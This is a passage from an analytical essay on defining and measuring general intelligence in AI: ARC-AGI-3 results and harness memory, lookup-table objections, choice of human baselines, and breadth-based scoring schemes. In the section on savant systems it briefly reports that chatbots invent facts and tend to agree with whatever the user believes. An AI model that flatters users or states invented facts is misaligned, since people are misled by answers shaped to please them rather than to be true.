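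OpenAI had complained about this in July. It found that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its explanation fits the later results for Astra.

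TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. Memory clearly made a large difference. But the title overstates the harness's role, because GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help in July and scored only 38.3%, on easier games. The features preserved work the model had done itself, and Astra's work was much better than Sol's.

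Which score we should use depends on the comparison. With the standard harness, every company's model is tested in the same way, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. For comparing Astra with people, the higher score seems fairer in one respect, since the human testers could remember their own reasoning. In that setup, Astra beat the human baseline on nearly every level and used about half as many actions on average. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, describes this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

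The foundation nevertheless says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks.

Chollet's definition gives another reason for caution, because the score counts a system's actions in the game but not what it learned beforehand. A model trained on thousands of similar games might need very few actions because it had far more relevant experience than a human newcomer. The foundation reduces this risk by keeping most of the games private and making them unlike the public ones. But it does not measure prior experience, and we cannot tell from the published scores how much Astra had.

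Later results on the public games provide little evidence about any of this. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports scores of 59.4% and 63.5% for the SARBLOH system. The foundation does not accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress towards AGI, because designers can prepare for those games. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 games by replaying human moves.

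### The lookup table

The replay program is a small, real version of the lookup table Maudlin imagined, which stores a reply to every message. Critics use the table to challenge Chen and colleagues' argument that it is inconsistent to demand more evidence of intelligence from a machine than from a person. We usually judge people from a few conversations, without examining their brains, and Chen and colleagues claim that models now provide stronger evidence than that. The critics answer that the table would pass the same test without being intelligent.

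The table shows that producing the right answers is not the same as being intelligent, but it is much less useful for explaining how any real system works. There are about 10^1,477 possible messages of just 1,000 characters drawn from 30 symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could build the table. A real system that replies sensibly to such a wide range of messages must exploit some structure in them. The replay program avoids the problem of size only because it handles 25 fixed games, and it would be useless on a new one.

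But a system with far less than a complete table can still rely heavily on what it has seen before. A comment on Leiter Reports that makes the lookup-table objection also explains why a machine's origin matters. A glance is usually enough to tell that fruit in a grocery store grew on a plant, but it would not be if we learned that many people had been making convincing imitations. Similarly, we know that other people have human brains and are not reading their answers from a phone, whereas engineers built language models to produce human-like text, and it is not prejudice to take this into account.

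Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's example of a law exam shows how much difference this can make. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person with a broad understanding of law has an 80% chance of passing, and a person without it has a 5% chance. If we start out thinking she is equally likely to have that understanding or lack it, a pass makes it 94% likely that she has it. Now suppose a model without that understanding would still have a 60% chance of passing, because its training included thousands of similar questions. From the same starting point, a pass makes it only 57% likely that the model has it.

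Chen and colleagues are right that we see little of most people's behaviour, but we also know a great deal about how people come to behave as they do. This means that we need tests on which prior training would help much less, not that machines lack general intelligence. In the exam example, if the questions were so unfamiliar that a model without broad understanding had only a 5% chance of passing, a pass would be as informative about the model as about the person.

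Maudlin's further demand, that a machine produce its answers in much the way we do, is harder to apply. The comment on Leiter Reports concedes that we don't understand how we produce ours. Until we understand that, it is hard to say which differences between a brain and a language model would matter.

### What Marcus and his co-authors add

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who include Marcus, argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, researchers trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then do the same with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people. Success with new examples of a familiar task is therefore not enough to show general intelligence, which should also cope with new kinds of task.

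They also describe a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models gave confident answers. In some medical tests, models answered accurately even when key information was missing, but their answers became unstable after small changes to the questions. Their accuracy on incomplete questions suggests that they may have seen those questions before.

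These are good reasons to distrust a high score. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and claim that behavioural similarity alone gives no insight into whether the underlying processes support general intelligence. Their own examples count against this, because the researchers found the models' weaknesses by changing the questions and observing the answers, without looking inside the models. We may learn little from similar behaviour on one test, but we would learn much more if the similarity held on tests designed to expose shortcuts.

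### New problems and transfer

Chen and colleagues argue that models do more than imitate, because they can solve new mathematical problems and because training them on computer code improves their reasoning in other domains. Solving new problems would show that models can go beyond their training examples, and the improvement from code would show that what they learn in one domain can help in another.

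In early 2026, the mathematical evidence was open to doubt. Models had helped solve some of the problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that these results came mainly from rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques. They add that some of the problems had remained open because few people had worked on them. According to a paper quoted on Leiter Reports, several supposedly new solutions had turned out to be in the literature already.

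That explanation fits later results less well. By July, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades. The problem was well known, so obscurity could not explain why nobody had solved it before. Yet the same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and even with its reasoning preserved, it scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester on the public games. We would confidently expect a person who proved a famous conjecture to be able to learn a simple puzzle game, but that inference would have been wrong for GPT-5.6 Sol.

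Astra does well at both the mathematics and the games, so the gap was not permanent. But we could not have predicted its success on the games from the mathematics alone, so that success is separate evidence. The same caution applies to other skills that usually go together in people.

Transfer from code to other domains is more directly relevant to generality. But it happens during training, when developers choose the data and train the model on an enormous amount of it. Sutskever's second student learned from 100 hours of practice, and nobody had to redesign her education. To match her, a model would have to learn from a little experience in one unfamiliar domain and apply what it learned in another.

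Some critics say that models can only interpolate, or fill in the gaps between examples they have seen. One contributor to Leiter Reports replies that interpolation is hard even to define for a large model. Each input has so many dimensions that almost any new one lies outside the training examples in some respect, and nobody can fully describe what a large part of the internet contains. The contributor thinks looking for the methods models use internally is more useful. For example, researchers have found circuits that pick up and continue a pattern that first appears in the prompt. Such evidence could help answer the lookup-table objection because it concerns how the model produces its answer.

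### What each side would have to show

People who infer general intelligence from behaviour need a record of how much relevant experience the model already had. They also need tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the model, because otherwise the developers may have done the learning. The tasks must be of several very different kinds, since one family of games cannot represent everything people learn.

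Researchers would also need longer tests. A person can finish most ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes, but the continual learning that Sutskever describes takes months or years. Researchers could give a model and several new recruits the same unfamiliar job for six months and compare how much each improved. They could then change the job and see whether the earlier experience helped.

Critics need to do more than show that a different process could have produced the same answers. If the process in current models is too limited for general intelligence, people should be able to learn something that the models cannot, and critics should say what it is before anyone runs the test. ARC Prize made this kind of prediction before launching ARC-AGI-3. It expected that an AI able to solve the games might still need many more actions than a person, but Astra proved that wrong within six months of the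 launch.

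## Are people a meaningful benchmark, and which people?

The two human figures for ARC-AGI-3 differ partly because 100% is what a group of testers managed between them, while 48% is for one typical tester.

Any claim that an AI can do "what a human can do" is ambiguous, because "a human" could mean the best expert at each task, a composite of many people who are each competent at something different, a typical adult, or any one individual. The same model can match one of these and fall short of another.

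### One model and four comparators

Suppose a model and some people take tests in mathematics, translating contracts, diagnosing illnesses from case notes, and working out from photographs how to load a removal van. The scores below are invented and out of 100.

| | Mathematics | Translation | Diagnosis | Loading a van | Does the model match this on every task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 95 | 85 | 80 | 65 | |
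| Best expert at each task | 99 | 98 | 95 | 95 | No, it falls short on all four |
| Composite, with a qualified person for each task | 75 | 80 | 75 | 80 | No, it falls short on the van |
| Typical adult | 20 | 5 | 15 | 60 | Yes |
| Ana, a translator | 30 | 80 | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| Ruth, a removals driver | 15 | 5 | 10 | 90 | No, it falls short on the van |

The model is general if it has to match the typical adult, but not if it has to match the composite. If we compare it with individuals, the verdict depends on which ones we choose. To match every individual, it would have to match the best expert at each task, since those experts are individuals too. Matching at least one individual would be much easier.

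Few adults would match the typical adult on everything, even though that standard looks like a natural compromise. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. One of its example systems scores above the median on all ten faculties. If people's scores on the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do the same (½ to the power of 10). But scores on mental tests correlate at about 0.5. If every pair of faculties correlated at that level and the scores followed a bell curve, about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten.

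Published comparisons use several of these standards. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, comes close to using the best expert at each task. It recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the human baseline. The usual human figure for GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level questions in several sciences, is closer to a composite. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in the relevant domains average about 70%, while the leading models it cites score 85 to 88%. Those models beat the average expert, but not necessarily the best one.

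Even with the same comparison group, the result depends on who took the test. Romero and colleagues complain that many human baselines come from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or the researchers' own collaborators. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, therefore asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Readers need these details to know what "expert-level" means.

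Romero and colleagues would replace these local baselines with a scale based on the whole world's population. A question's level is −log_B(p), where p is the share of people who would answer it correctly and B is a base that they estimate for each ability. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so they ask a language model to estimate p from the results of smaller groups. Their best estimates were close when they predicted a full sample's results from part of it, but they could not check their estimates for the world population this way.

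*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison rather than a definition, because people differ from one another. That seems right, but a comparison can still be useful as long as it specifies which people it refers to.

### A bar that no individual could pass

Chen and colleagues think the first two comparators are the wrong standard for general intelligence. No individual is the best in the world at every task, or even competent in every field. If general intelligence required either, nobody would have it. Chen and colleagues therefore compare models with individual people.

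The argument is sound if people are the standard example of general intelligence. One reply is that AGI was instead meant to name a machine that could stand in for people across the board. Gubrud's 1997 definition required systems to be usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's similar 2014 claim that profound new issues arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board".

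No individual could do this. Ana and a hospital's surgeons could not do each other's jobs. The composite can still be used here, because the question is whether machines could replace a whole workforce, not whether they are as intelligent as one of its members. The reply is therefore compatible with Chen and colleagues' claim about general intelligence, but not with their use of the term "AGI" for a system that has only an individual's abilities.

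The individual and composite standards are closer if being general means being able to learn. Ruth cannot translate contracts, but she might have become a translator if she had studied languages instead of learning to drive a van. The composite consists of people who started with broadly similar abilities to learn and then specialised. A company with a model that could learn as Ruth does could train many copies for different jobs and cover much of what the composite can do. It could not do this with a model that matched only Ruth's present skills. The two standards would still differ, because not everyone could master every profession.

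At the other extreme, matching an arbitrary individual may be too easy. Ana, for example, is poor at planning how to load a van. A model that had to match only her could fail at this task, which most adults manage, and still pass. Chen and colleagues' argument rules out bars that are too high, but it does not establish which individual to use.

### Is the human standard shifting, vague and unprincipled?

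Chilson and Schwitzgebel have broader objections to the human standard. They call it shifting, vague and "arguably unprincipled".

Some people say the standard for intelligence shifts because an achievement stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine manages it. Chollet answered this complaint in the case of chess. It is reasonable to drop a test that turned out to measure less than people thought, but a critic who drops every test a machine passes has no standard.

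The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone trying to make "human-level" precise. That person would have to list the types of task, decide how much each counts, score the system on all of them and combine the scores. One method might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would give a very different number.

This happens with the invented scores above. If all four tasks count equally, the model averages 81 and the composite 78, so the model is ahead. If loading the van counts three times as much as each other task, the model averages 76 and the composite still averages 78, so the composite is ahead. Only the weighting has changed, and it is hard to see what fact about intelligence could determine how much loading the van should count.

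Chilson and Schwitzgebel press the third charge by asking why apes are not the standard for AGI. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, although they are bad at spelling. Besides the limits that LeCun and Chollet describe, people have a small working memory, read slowly and soon forget what they have learned. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that putting a server in a desert without power would be as unfair as putting a person in a dolphin's environment. Defining generality by human strengths gives special weight to what one species happens to do well.

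*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of how people judge the success of species. It argues that people choose criteria such as technology and cultural complexity, which are products of general intelligence, and then conclude that general intelligence is the key to success. The paper also argues that general intelligence would waste resources in a stable and predictable environment.

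If apes are general, a system can be general without reaching the human level. It is at least reasonable to consider apes general, since chimpanzees matched two-year-old children on the physical tasks in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment. But a system that did reach the human level would then be general too, because people have more breadth than apes.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish familiar intelligence from strange intelligence rather than ranking minds on a single scale. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, in its behavior or in its mechanisms. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. They expect AI to be stranger than either, with superhuman and subhuman abilities in the same system, sometimes in the same domain.

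GPT-5.6 Sol was strange in this sense because it solved a famous mathematical conjecture but did badly at simple puzzle games. Mitchell gives a smaller example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. In a word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant details like this to problems from a standard school mathematics test, several models of the time did much worse.

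Mitchell says that in people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, but that this is not true of AI. This is compatible with Ilić and Gignac's finding that models' scores on different tests are strongly correlated, because the correlation compares models with each other. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 at mathematics, and 45, 40 and 35 at loading vans. The scores correlate perfectly, because each model's score at loading vans is half its score at mathematics. But all three are far better at mathematics, so a high mathematics score would still be a poor guide to whether a model could do a removals driver's job.

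Some arithmetic mistakes would make us doubt that a person understood arithmetic at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a few odd errors should not make us doubt a machine's general intelligence in the same way. They discuss programs that label images correctly in a huge range of conditions but make absurd mistakes when someone alters an image in ways people cannot see. Critics took these mistakes as proof that the programs did not understand what they were labelling, but a 2019 study found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people do not notice. People also misjudge optical illusions, and nobody infers from this that they lack general intelligence.

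Success on a test is also weaker evidence of wider abilities in a strange intelligence. A high IQ score may go with a wider set of abilities in people, but that connection may hold only in our species, so a model with the same score might have none of those abilities.

So on Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, neither one ridiculous answer nor an IQ score is enough to settle whether a model is general. Errors still count against generality if there are enough of them, because a model that fails at many kinds of task has a narrower range. An employer may also care about a single kind of error much more than a philosopher would. If a model occasionally invents a clause when translating a contract, that may not count much against its generality, but nobody could leave it to do Ana's job unsupervised.

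### Savant systems and strict AGI

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on a distinction that the philosopher Susan Schneider draws in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024). She uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. She contrasts it with a savant system, which is far better than people in some ways and has significant deficits in others.

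Schneider thinks savant systems can be general. She counts dogs and octopuses as general intelligences because they combine different kinds of information and respond flexibly to new situations. By that standard, she argues, chatbots that work with text, images and speech are also general intelligences, but not strict AGIs. They invent facts, tend to agree with what the user believes and sometimes behave erratically, to a degree unusual in people. They can also write ten pages in seconds, which no person can do.

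Schneider concludes that AI may never become strict AGI, even if developers correct every deficit, because they would also have to make the model slower and less knowledgeable. Nobody is likely to do that just to satisfy a definition. She warns that people who wait for a machine that behaves just like them could overlook a much more capable one.

Her conclusion follows from the word "indistinguishable". Most current definitions require only that an AGI be at least as capable as people. Under those definitions, a savant system with no remaining deficits would be an AGI despite its superhuman abilities. Strict AGI is useful as a description of human-like AI in the fullest sense, but as a definition of AGI it would exclude a system for exceeding human abilities.

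Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with most of this but prefer "strange" to "savant", which comes from savant syndrome, a label many autistic people consider deeply problematic.

### Why people remain the usual benchmark

The best defence of the human benchmark is that people are the clearest case of general intelligence we have, whether or not greater intelligence is possible. Researchers can argue about whether an octopus or a language model has general intelligence, but most would accept that if anything does, people do. Goldfeder and colleagues, who oppose definitions based on people, report that defenders of such definitions treat human generality as the only example available.

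Researchers can also measure human performance by giving people the same instructions, tools and tasks as models, and can draw on decades of psychology when choosing what to test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that human performance is a steadier point of comparison than the latest AI results, which newer models soon overtake. A universal measure like Legg and Hutter's is less tied to one species, but nobody can calculate it.

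The tasks people do are also the ones most people want to know about. Romero and colleagues argue that comparing AI with people is critical for judging which jobs AI could automate and for explaining its risks to policymakers and the public, who already have some idea of what a person can do. A hospital could not use a score averaged over every computable environment to judge whether a system could read its scans.

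It also doesn't matter much that the benchmark is centred on people. Romero and colleagues point out that units of measurement often start from something familiar. James Watt measured engines in horsepower, and we can use the same unit for a light bulb. Using it doesn't imply that an engine must resemble a horse, or that horses are the most powerful things there are. Similarly, we can use people as the unit without requiring a machine to think as they do. Burnell and colleagues take this approach with their ten faculties, which describe what a system can do rather than how it does it.

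I don't think the comparison with horsepower answers the charge of vagueness equally well, because horsepower measures only one quantity. Burnell and colleagues avoid part of the problem by reporting a profile of ten scores instead of a single total. They also accept that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have abilities with no human equivalent. But someone still has to combine several tasks into each score and decide which profiles are good enough.

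Existing measurements are also limited because most tests set clear problems under controlled conditions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that human intelligence often shows most clearly when goals conflict, information is incomplete and nobody has had a chance to prepare. This is a reason to measure people in those conditions too, which would be harder but possible.

### Sufficient for generality, or necessary?

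Some researchers treat matching the human range of abilities as sufficient for generality, while others treat it as necessary, and the two claims are easy to confuse. The argument from people to AGI needs only the first claim, that any machine with the human range is general. Critics rely on the second when they say that a model is not AGI because it cannot do something any child can do.

The question about apes counts against the second use. So does strange intelligence, because a system could have a very wide range and still be unable to do some things people find easy. Chen and colleagues' argument also counts against it. If individuals have general intelligence without matching the composite, matching it cannot be necessary for general intelligence. Matching it could still be sufficient, since a machine that did so would have a wider range than any person.

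The first use faces different objections. If LeCun is right that people are specialised, a machine could match them and still be specialised. If generality is the ability to learn, a machine could match everything people can already do without being general. Doubts about applying human tests to machines are less fundamental, because they make it harder to show that a model has matched people but leave open whether matching them would be enough.

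Vagueness affects both uses, though not in every case. A model that was at least as good as the composite at every task would match or beat it however we weighted the tasks. The weights matter when a model is better at some tasks and worse at others, as current models are. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition, so in March 2026 researchers could not reliably compare a model with even one ordinary adult across all ten faculties. A model that fell short on one faculty would not have the human range, but it might still be general. To judge that, we would need to decide how many kinds of task a general intelligence must handle and which failures it can have.

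## Should generality be measured by breadth of tasks?

It may be possible to judge generality without referring to people. A system would count as more general if it could handle more kinds of task, however it works and whether or not a person could do them. An octopus, a translator and a language model could all get a score. Nobody would have to show first that human intelligence is general, and a model would not fail just because it lacks some ability that every child has.

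Breadth of tasks is one way to measure generality in the comparative sense. But whoever designs the measurement has to choose which tasks to count, what level of performance counts as success, and how to combine the results. Any of these choices can change which of two systems ranks as more general.

### Two systems and three choices

Suppose one system scores 100 out of 100 in mathematics, law, translation and programming but 0 in housework, and another scores 70 in all five.

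| Method | Uneven system | Even system | Which is more general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five domains | 80 | 70 | Uneven |
| Average, counting cooking, cleaning and repairs as separate domains | 57 | 70 | Even |
| Number of domains with a score of at least 60 | 4 | 5 | Even |
| Number of domains with a score of at least 80 | 4 | 0 | Uneven |
| Lowest score | 0 | 70 | Even |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 70 | Even |

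The geometric mean of five scores is the fifth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero.

Both systems stay the same in every row. Dividing housework into three domains reverses their ranking by average, and raising the pass mark from 60 to 80 reverses their ranking by count. None of these methods is a mistake. Someone who needs a robot for the home has good reason to use the lowest score, while a law firm probably doesn't care about the zero.

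### Google DeepMind's two frameworks

In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed Levels of AGI, a framework that rates a system's generality separately from its performance. Under it, a chess program has high performance but low generality. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *AGI Defined*, Morris's team applied the label "emerging AGI" to the large multimodal models of the time, which could handle images as well as text.

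Goldfeder and colleagues object that the definition is not feasible. It requires a system to perform a wide range of tasks at or above human level, and they think no system with finite resources could perform so many without first adapting to each. But the range doesn't have to be infinite, and an ordinary adult already does a great many things at human level with a finite brain. A bigger problem is that the definition doesn't specify how many tasks count as "wide", so two people could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about how general it is.

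The newer framework by Burnell and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, is more specific about which tasks to count. It lists ten faculties, including memory, attention, problem solving, generation (producing speech, text or movements) and executive functions such as planning. For each faculty, testers would measure what percentage of a sample of people the system outperforms. A system in the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring it to match the best person instead, but the best score in a sample is hard to estimate reliably.

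They also recommend testing a whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They admit that, awkwardly, this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it. This is a little like concluding that giving a person a calculator makes her more intelligent.

The framework did not come with a complete set of tests. Google DeepMind launched a public competition to build some of them.

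### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further and produces a single score. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Its tasks are based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of research on test scores. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

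| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and the project's website gives figures only for these two models.

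Hendrycks and colleagues start from almost the same idea as Chen and colleagues, that general intelligence consists of breadth and depth across human cognition. Yet their papers, published within four months of each other, reached opposite conclusions about language models. Much of the disagreement comes from which abilities they emphasise. Chen and colleagues emphasise conversation, olympiad problems and expert reasoning, where models were strong. Hendrycks and colleagues give storing new memories as much weight as all of mathematics, and GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage.

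Each domain has a maximum of 10 points. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proved a famous conjecture would score no higher there. This limit is sensible in a measure of breadth because it prevents extreme performance in one domain from hiding a gap in another.

The division into ten is harder to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues count working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval as three abilities, whereas Burnell and colleagues list memory as one faculty. If we average the three and count the result as one ability out of eight, GPT-5's total rises from 57% to about 65%, while GPT-4's rises only from 27% to 29%. Hendrycks and colleagues also give speed a tenth of the total, but Burnell and colleagues exclude it from their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

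### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

An average lets a system make up for failure at one thing by doing well at another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, because abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and lasting learning needs long-term memory. He therefore uses a family of averages:

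M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and as p goes to negative infinity, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates the result for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues now give GPT-5 a total of 57%.

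The stricter averages are very sensitive to scores near zero. Strictly, GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because it scored 0 for memory storage. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1%, the mean would have been about 39%. No practical test could reliably tell an ability of 0% from one of 1%, so the exact result is hard to trust.

A geometric mean can also make small improvements look large. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30%, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54%. A developer could then claim that adding one memory feature had brought its model halfway to AGI.

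As evidence for his measure, Fourati points out that its result of 24% is closer than the ordinary average of 58% to GPT-5 models' scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved is a different quantity from a percentage of human ability, and scores on an easier set of puzzles would have been closer to the ordinary average.

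The stricter averages can give the wrong result for a woman who has been deaf from birth. She might score zero for auditory processing, which would make both her lowest score and her geometric mean zero. But she can reason, learn a trade and hold a conversation in sign language, and nobody would say she lacks general intelligence. Fourati is right that some weaknesses undermine all the other abilities, but whether a particular weakness does so depends on what those abilities need. A formula that treats a zero the same way in any of the ten abilities ignores this.

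The disagreement over averages matters much less for deciding whether a system is AGI on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. No ability can score more than its maximum, so a system averages 100% only if it gets full marks on all ten, and every formula in the family then gives 100%. The choice of formula affects how close a system below 100% appears to be to AGI.

We could instead report a system's average level and its evenness separately. In the earlier example, the uneven system has the higher average, while the even system scores the same in every domain. But a system that scores 5 in every domain is just as even, so evenness means little unless we also know the level.

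### Where the task lists come from

Measuring generality by breadth of tasks was supposed to replace the human standard, but people write the lists of tasks, and they mostly include things that people do. Minsky's 1970 predictions also included telling a joke and having a fight, as Scientific American reports. A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* quotes Turing, who liked the question-and-answer format because it could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour that we wish to include". None of these tests measures abilities that people lack, such as echolocation or controlling eight arms.

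The list that Hendrycks and colleagues use is based just as much on human abilities. It includes humming or playing along to a beat, naming common objects quickly and moving a mouse pointer accurately. They leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than "its actuators or sensors". That is reasonable, but a roboticist could choose to include them.

How we count kinds of task also depends on patterns in human performance. Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory groups tasks largely by whether people who do well at one tend to do well at another. Tasks may group differently for models, as the clusters in Krakauer's small sample suggest. If psychologists had studied only language models, they might have identified a different number of abilities and drawn different boundaries between them. A system that covers ten abilities by the human count might then cover six by the model-based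 count.

Some researchers have tried to avoid human tasks altogether. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test uses a program to generate interactive environments, and it can test agents that think at very different speeds. Generating environments this way removes most of the obviously human content, but someone still has to write the program, and its design makes some kinds of environment more common than others.

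So the best-developed measures of breadth measure how much of the human range a system covers. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably agree, since they call people "the only existing example of general intelligence". Their measure replaces a vague comparison to people with a specific one, but the question of whether people are general remains.

### Is generality relative to a set of tasks?

Angshul Majumdar makes a stronger claim in *The Relativity of AGI*. He argues that a system can be general only relative to a distribution of tasks, meaning a collection of tasks with a probability for each. He writes his definition as:

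AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Under this definition, whether an agent A is an AGI depends on a family of tasks T, the probabilities μ of those tasks, a performance measure Π, and a budget B of computing, time and other resources. The agent must meet nine conditions, such as succeeding at nearly all tasks drawn from the distribution, adapting to a new task within a limit, and doing better on new tasks because of what it learned from earlier ones.

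Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks but not another. To prove it, he picks one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly. He argues that the agent meets the conditions for AGI under a distribution containing only the first task, but not under one containing only the second.

The theorem does not show much, because the definition already includes the task distribution μ. It is unsurprising that changing μ can change whether a system counts as general, and this does not rule out definitions without μ. The proof also depends on distributions that nobody would use to measure generality. Majumdar intends his breadth condition to exclude systems that can do only one thing, but a chess program would meet it if chess were the only task. A better definition would require the distribution to cover a wide range of tasks, so the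 one-task proof would fail. The proof also omits the conditions on transfer and tool use, which a system may not meet even if it scores highly on one task.

In his second theorem, Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from being an AGI. But his proof needs a change larger than the share of failures the definition allows. If an AGI may fail on 5% of tasks and a system currently fails on 1%, the distribution would have to shift by more than 4 percentage points toward tasks it fails on to push it over the limit. An arbitrarily small change would be enough only if the system were already at the limit. The theorem gives a good reason to report how far below the limit a system is, but it does not show that every claim of generality is fragile.

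In another theorem, Majumdar proves that an agent's lowest possible weighted average on a fixed list of tasks is its score on its worst task, since that task could get all the weight. In the earlier example, the uneven system could average anything from 0 to 100 depending on the weights, while the even system would always average 70.

Majumdar takes this to show that no threshold can define AGI independently of the task distribution μ. But his own result implies one for a fixed list of tasks. If a system scores at least 70 on every task, its average is at least 70 under every weighting, so we don't need to agree on weights. This standard is demanding, and it still depends on which tasks are on the list.

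Majumdar also argues that no program could correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which is about programs that may run forever, but his agents have fixed budgets. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit, a tester could run the agent on each task and check the results. Even if he were right, that would not stop anyone from judging a particular agent.

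The formal results therefore support a more modest claim than the paper's title suggests. Anyone who calls a system general should say for which tasks, because whether it counts as general can depend on them. Comparisons between people also depend on the tasks. Ana is a more capable worker than Ruth if the work involves contracts, but less capable if it involves removal vans.

### Lists that people can inspect

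Defenders of breadth can accept all of this and reply that an explicit list at least shows what choices were made. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of well-scoped tasks rather than a fixed dataset. Anyone can check by hand whether a system can do the tasks, and testers can use better evaluations as they become available. Someone who thinks three memory abilities are too many can say so and recalculate the total, which they couldn't do with a bare claim that a system is "human-level".

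The reply is good, although publishing the list makes it easier to prepare for the test. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* recommends what it calls a Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge designs any task they like and doesn't reveal it in advance to the machine or to the person taking the same test, so developers can't train for it. But two judges might set very different tasks, which would make their results hard to compare, and nobody could check beforehand whether a judge's choices were fair. Burnell and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the faculties are public, the individual questions stay private, and an independent third party audits both the questions and the results.

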